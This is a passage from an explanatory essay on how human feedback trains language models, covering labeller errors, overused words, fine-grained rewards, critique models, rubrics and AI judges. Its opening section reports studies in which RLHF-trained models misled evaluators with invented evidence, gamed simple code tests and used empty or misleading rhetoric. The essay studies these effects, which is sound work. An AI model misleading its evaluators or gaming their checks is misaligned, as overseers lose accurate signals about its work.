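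The evaluators were still trying to judge correctly. They earned more money for correct verdicts, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, contradictions were the most common reason for rejecting a wrong explanation, so training had made one of the most useful warning signs less common. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests.

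As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning alone therefore can't explain the results, which makes this study the strongest evidence here that a flawed reward causes the problem.

However, the control doesn't fully isolate the effect of labelling. A reward model can misjudge an answer that its labellers would have judged correctly, and the programming reward used no human ratings. The reading task was also very hard. Reading the passage alone would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, so people with more time might have caught many more errors. The language models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to today's much larger models.

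*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. In a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. The study compared the model before and after RLHF, so it shows the effect of the whole procedure but can't separate the raters' mistakes from the reward model's.

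### Where do the overused words come from?

Training may also amplify labellers' taste in words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) investigated why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The base version had learned only to predict text, while the Instruct version had also learned from human preferences. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

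The Instruct model had also received other training, including in following instructions and in safety, so this comparison can't show that labellers were responsible. Juzek and Ward therefore ran an experiment with people. They made 30 pairs of AI-written abstracts of similar length, each with one version containing many of the suspect words and one containing few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire labellers. After excluding hurried and inattentive participants, they had 4,039 ratings from 213 people. Participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

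Juzek and Ward argue that training can scale up such slight preferences, which is possible if the KL penalty is weak. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. With a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.03, that gap would multiply the odds of the wordier version by about 25.

It is less certain whether the preference is real. The main test found it highly significant, but treated every rating as independent even though each person gave about 19. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and between abstracts, also gave 52.4%. However, its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true preference could plausibly be from 49% to 56%. The significance reported for that analysis shows only that the figure is above zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%.

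"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, also fits the theory badly. When the wordier version in a pair contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may now stand out, as "delve" does. The people who labelled Llama's training data may have reacted differently, but this experiment can't show that they liked the word.

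The evidence that RLHF causes models to overuse the "not X but Y" construction is weaker still. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) names RLHF as probably the decisive cause, but acknowledges that this is an inference from research on single words. It compares human writing with text from tuned models but not from a base model, so it can't show when the overuse began. Models could also have learned the construction from advertising copy and motivational posts in their original training text.

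### Do labellers prefer typical text?

If a user asks a chatbot five times for a joke about coffee, it may tell the same joke five times. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of this repetition to labellers' preference for familiar text. They treat a response as typical if a base model would be likely to write it, and assume that the reward has two main parts:

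r = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

If α is above zero, labellers favour the more typical of two equally good responses. To estimate it, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness scores from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, and tested whether labellers rated the more typical response as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

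In theory, even a small α reduces variety. Under ideal training, the probability of each equally good response becomes proportional to its starting probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose that before training, a model tells three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The first joke's share rises to 66% if α equals β, and to 92% if α is four times β.

The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in this calculation because it comes from the log-probability per token, whereas the formula in *Verbalized Sampling* uses the log-probability of the whole response. The size of the effect in a real model therefore remains uncertain.

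If two responses have the same correctness score, the more typical one may still be clearer or better organised, in which case labellers had good reason to call it more helpful. To rule this out, the researchers would need to vary how typical a text is while keeping its clarity the same.

Other stages of training can also reduce variety. The researchers mention fine-tuning on written examples, rigid chat formats and the penalty term in reinforcement learning. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examined prompts that called for an even spread of answers across several options. The models gave the same option more than 94% of the time, which the paper links to instruction training. Developers can do much of that training with example answers alone, before anyone compares two responses.

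To measure how much labellers contribute to the loss of variety, a developer could train two copies of one fine-tuned model on preferences. One copy would learn from the original labels, and the other from a set balanced so that typical responses won no more often than unusual ones of the same quality. If the second copy told a wider range of coffee jokes, the difference would probably be due to the labels.

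## What makes the ratings more reliable?

When a labeller picks one answer over another, the developer doesn't learn what was wrong with the rejected answer. To find out, the developer can ask labellers to mark each fault, then train a separate reward model for each kind of fault.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested this on questions that a small model had to answer from Wikipedia passages. Labellers highlighted stretches of text that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and stretches with facts that the passages contradicted or didn't mention. They also noted missing information and corrected the answer. Three reward models learned from these marks. They scored each clause for relevance, each sentence for facts and the whole answer for completeness, and the total reward was a weighted sum:

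R = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × facts + 0.3 × completeness − the usual penalty for drift

As the model finishes each clause or sentence, it receives a relevance or fact score of +1 if no error is predicted there and −1 if one is. In the ibuprofen example, response A would lose credit for the sentence with the false claim but keep its credit for the sympathetic opening.

Two labellers marked the same 300 answers. They agreed on relevance for 83% of clauses, on facts for 92% of sentences and on completeness for 85% of answers. If errors were about as common as in the training data, the kappas would be roughly 0.66, 0.8 and 0.6. The labellers seldom highlighted exactly the same words.

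The model trained on separate rewards made fewer errors of all three kinds than a model trained on overall choices. The evidence that people preferred its answers is weaker. In 200 comparisons of overall quality, its answers won 30.5% and lost 24.5% (about 61 wins to 49), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues report that detailed feedback and comparisons each took about six minutes and cost about $1.65 per question. In that time, a labeller either marked and corrected one answer or compared four answers in all six possible pairs, so detailed feedback cost more per answer.

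With separate rewards, the developer also has to choose how to weight them. When the researchers raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the fact model accepted fell from 86% to 76%. The order in which labellers check for errors also matters. They checked facts only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant or repetitive, so a false statement in an irrelevant passage was marked only as irrelevant. Where safety is a concern, labellers should check facts before relevance and repetition.

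### Gold items for each criterion

Marking faults separately helps only if labellers can find them. Wu and colleagues set a five-question qualification task, reviewed about 70 submissions by hand and chose 15 people. They didn't compare these labellers with an unscreened group, so it's unclear how much the screening helped. A labeller who is poor at checking facts can still pass a test with a single overall score, so a project should set a separate pass mark for each criterion.

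For facts, a project can plant an error in a good answer and see which labellers find it. OpenAI did something similar with code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors also tried to ensure that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than those labellers had caught in ordinary work, so a labeller's score on planted errors may differ from the share of real errors they catch.

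Measuring precisely how often a labeller catches errors is expensive. A labeller who finds 60 of 100 planted errors could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 50% to 69%. At five minutes per item and $16 an hour, those 100 items take more than eight hours and cost about $133. A project can spread the cost by mixing one of these items into every 20 ordinary tasks.

Gold items are suited to checking whether ratings of tone follow a house style, since, as Coyne argues, they test whether labellers conform to the designers' judgement. To check ratings of a labeller's own reaction, for example to a condolence note, a project can instead give the same labeller some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend small sets of repeated items as an affordable check. They found that in 20% of cases in the PRISM ratings, the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges at least 15 points apart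 out of 100.

### Sending each item to a person or a model

Each human label is more useful if people judge only the comparisons that an AI model is likely to get wrong. Miranda and colleagues explored this in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), and several newer methods take the same approach.

*RLTHF* (2025) started with labels from GPT-4o and replaced selected ones with human labels over several rounds. On HH-RLHF, the set of crowd workers' choices described in the previous section, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on only 6% of the data. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. This saves a lot of human labelling, but accuracy here means agreement with human choices, so if the crowd preferred a warm but false answer, a method that made the same choice would be scored as accurate.

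The project still has to decide which comparisons to send. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, estimate how wrong the AI label is likely to be. Let p be the probability that the labelling model gives to response A winning, and m the average probability from three other models. Then:

expected error = m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p²

| Labelling model (p) | Other models (m) | Expected error |
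|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

People first get the comparisons in the middle row, where the labelling model is confident and the others are not. If they were sent comparisons based only on the labelling model's uncertainty, they would get those in the top row first.

In Ding and colleagues' tests, using "human" labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between a model trained only on AI labels and one trained only on correct labels. However, the preferences were synthetic, and the "human" labels came from the dataset. The result shows that the selection rule works when every human label is correct, but no pool of labellers can guarantee that.

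The formula can also miss a mistake that all the models share. If all four models give 95% to a dangerous answer, the expected error is only about 0.05, so a person is unlikely to see the comparison. Medical claims should therefore go to a qualified person however confident the models are.

Routing items between people and models is more likely to save money than to raise accuracy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks in six fields. The methods they tried for combining people and models added little, on average, to whichever was better alone, even though the two made different mistakes and combining them could in principle have helped a great deal. When Jain and colleagues sent the hardest sentences to people, the gain was only 1.6 percentage points before they added any AI help.

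### Showing labellers a critique

A model can help labellers by pointing out possible faults for them to check, rather than producing some of the labels itself. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to quote a passage from an answer and say what was wrong with it. It was built for code, where contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique unaided. On code with naturally occurring errors, judges preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

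Contractors who started from the model's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and they included fewer invented bugs than the model did. They often deleted the model's comments but added their own less often. The method is therefore better at removing invented bugs than at catching bugs the model missed. Longer critiques listed more real bugs but also more invented ones.

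The researchers then tried the critic on ordinary ChatGPT training data, most of it not code. They took answers that one labeller had rated "flawless" and kept those in which the critic found a problem. In 24% of these cases, a person who read the critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second labeller gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that the first had rated flawless.

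The 24% is a share of the answers the critic flagged, while the second labeller's percentage is a share of all answers rated flawless. If the critic had flagged a quarter of those answers, the 24% would come to 6% of the total, no more than a second labeller found unaided. The critic would still have been useful, because people would have had to reread only a quarter of the answers. Some labellers may also have lowered a rating because the critique was persuasive.

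McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether critiques improve the trained model. They warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases, which would do more damage than random mistakes.

Later research supports the warning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cautions that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of asking them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Shi and colleagues found that people with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

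Labellers should reach their own verdict before they see the model's, as in fact-checking. The project should keep both that verdict and any revision, to measure how often the model's critique changed a labeller's mind and, on gold items, whether the change was for the better.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric replaces the question "Which answer is better?" with a list of specific checks. An AI judge scores the answer on every check, and the weighted average of the scores becomes the reward. Lv and colleagues use a format from Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), in which each check has a title, a description and a weight.

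An invented rubric for the ibuprofen question shows how much depends on its author:

| Check | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen with a blood thinner | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Acknowledges the daughter's fear | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives a clear next step for tonight | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Weighted average | | 0.50 | 0.56 |

B wins narrowly, but if the author raises the weight for the daughter's fear from 3 to 5, A wins by 0.58 to 0.47. The dangerous answer would then win because of one person's choice of weight, even if every judge agreed on every check. An author who wants the warning to decide the result should make it a condition for passing.

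Lv and colleagues try to avoid relying on any one author's rubric by learning rubrics from people's choices. Their model writes a rubric for each question and receives a reward of +1 if the rubric gives the higher score to the report people preferred, or −1 if it doesn't. An AI judge also rewards rubrics that look coherent and complete.

The learned rubrics picked the preferred report 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without this training. Most of the gain came from human choices. The same model reached 64.8% when trained on human choices alone, and 61.5% when trained only on the AI judge's opinion of its rubrics. The test set had only about 565 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points.

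The learned rubrics also worked better than GPT-5's for training a research agent, which scored 49.3 on a public benchmark with the learned rubrics and 43.4 with GPT-5's. But AI judges scored the agent's output in both training and the benchmark, so part of the gain could come from writing that AI judges overrate.

People had to make about 17,000 judgements. The model can then write rubrics for new questions without help from another expert, but applying the rubrics during training required a large cluster of processors.

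Learning a rubric from labellers' choices doesn't correct mistakes in those choices. If most labellers had picked response A for its warmth, a rubric that rewarded reassurance would have earned +1. The advantage over an ordinary reward model is that a pharmacist could read the rubric, notice that it has no check for bleeding and add one.

### Can AI judges replace labellers?

Developers turned to AI judges mainly to save money. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes an early compromise, in which an AI model judged which answers were harmless and people judged which were helpful.

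Wang and colleagues note that two public datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 instead of human labellers. Its labels were better than carelessly collected human ones, but they were limited by GPT-4's accuracy, which was 86.0% on a standard test of preference judgements. The best reward models trained on careful human labels did substantially better. GPT-4 also favoured its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. Current models are much better judges, but a company that uses one model to judge its successor should still test for this bias.

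An AI judge may also share the labellers' biases, because developers usually train such models on human preferences. Adding more judges wouldn't help if they all favoured confident prose. A developer could test for this bias with the fluency experiment described earlier.

The case for replacing human raters with AI is stronger for checking facts than for judging taste. Jain and colleagues' AI system checked facts more accurately than individual raters did. But when people judged the usefulness, coherence and completeness of research reports in Lv and colleagues' study, GPT-5 often disagreed with the majority. These tasks differ too much to compare exactly, but a generalist's opinion of a condolence note seems harder to replace than a hurried search for a date.

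Employers' hiring also supports this. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though these companies had the strongest models.

### Keeping the disagreement

If seven in ten labellers find response A's opening comforting, the simplest way to keep the disagreement is to use 70% as the reward model's training target. With a target of 100%, the model's penalty keeps falling as the gap between rewards grows, so training pushes it towards certainty that the ratings don't support.

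The project has to store an anonymous labeller code with each rating so it can tell whether ratings conflict because individual labellers are inconsistent or because groups of labellers have opposite tastes. It could then train a model to predict different people's preferences, or at least check whether the same people always dislike expressions of sympathy.

Projects with limited budgets can also miss minority tastes if they maximise average accuracy. Ding and colleagues prove that this approach can leave one group badly represented even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's needs. Their method gives priority to people whose preferences the AI labels predict poorly. With the stronger of its two settings, a person whose labels score 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 gets about two and a half times the priority of someone at 0.9, if a new label would improve both equally.

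Measuring disagreement on a single answer takes many labels. If seven of ten labellers like the opening, the true share of labellers who would like it could be from 40% to 89%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%. Few projects can afford 100 labels per answer, so it makes more sense to estimate the share for a type of answer, such as medical answers that open with sympathy.

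When ratings disagree, Ghafouri and colleagues propose discarding or giving less weight to those that don't reflect a preference, rewriting questions that people interpret differently, and keeping differences that remain stable when the question is repeated. If the disagreement is about a fact, the developer can look it up instead.

### A workflow for the ibuprofen question

The following invented workflow combines several of these remedies.

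A pharmacist sees the daughter's message and the sentences about ibuprofen from each response, without the sympathy or the other advice. She marks A's claim as false and dangerous and B's as correct. This takes four minutes and produces two labels.

Five generalists independently read both full responses and rate each one from 1 to 5 for tone and clarity. The instructions on the form are to leave truth out of the scores and note anything that looks false in a separate box. The generalists don't see the pharmacist's verdict, so it can't influence their scores. Each person spends two minutes and gives four ratings.

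| | Tone | Average | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5, 5, 4, 5, 2 | 4.2 | 5, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4.4 |
| Response B | 2, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 2.2 |

The project has stated its rule in advance:

1. A response with a dangerous false claim can't win.
2. If both responses pass, the one with the higher average for tone and clarity wins, provided the gap is at least half a point. Otherwise they tie.
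3. If both fail, neither wins, and a writer produces a new answer.

B wins under the first part of the rule, although A is ahead by more than two points on both tone and clarity. If the project records only "B is better", a reward model might learn that cold, badly ordered answers are good. The project should instead train a fact model on the pharmacist's verdicts and a style model on the generalists' ratings. It should also keep the rating of 2 that one person gave A for tone.

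The table compares this with one generalist giving an overall rating after a quick search. It uses assumed pay of $16 an hour for generalists and $60 for the pharmacist.

| | One overall rating | Workflow |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 6 |
| Labels | 1 | 22 |
| Minutes of work | 5 | 14 |
| Cost | $1.33 | $6.67 |

In about the same time, the project could collect three overall ratings and take a majority vote. But if only 36% of labels go to B, as in the previous section's example, a majority of three would choose B only about 30% of the time. The workflow chooses B whenever the pharmacist is right. Nobody can outvote her when she is wrong, though, so the project should have a second pharmacist recheck a sample of her verdicts.

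The project can also save money by asking the pharmacist first. Once she rejects A, B wins after four minutes and two labels, and the generalists are needed only if the project also wants to train the style model. She can reuse her verdict whenever another response makes the same claim about ibuprofen, while the generalists have to judge the tone of each new response.
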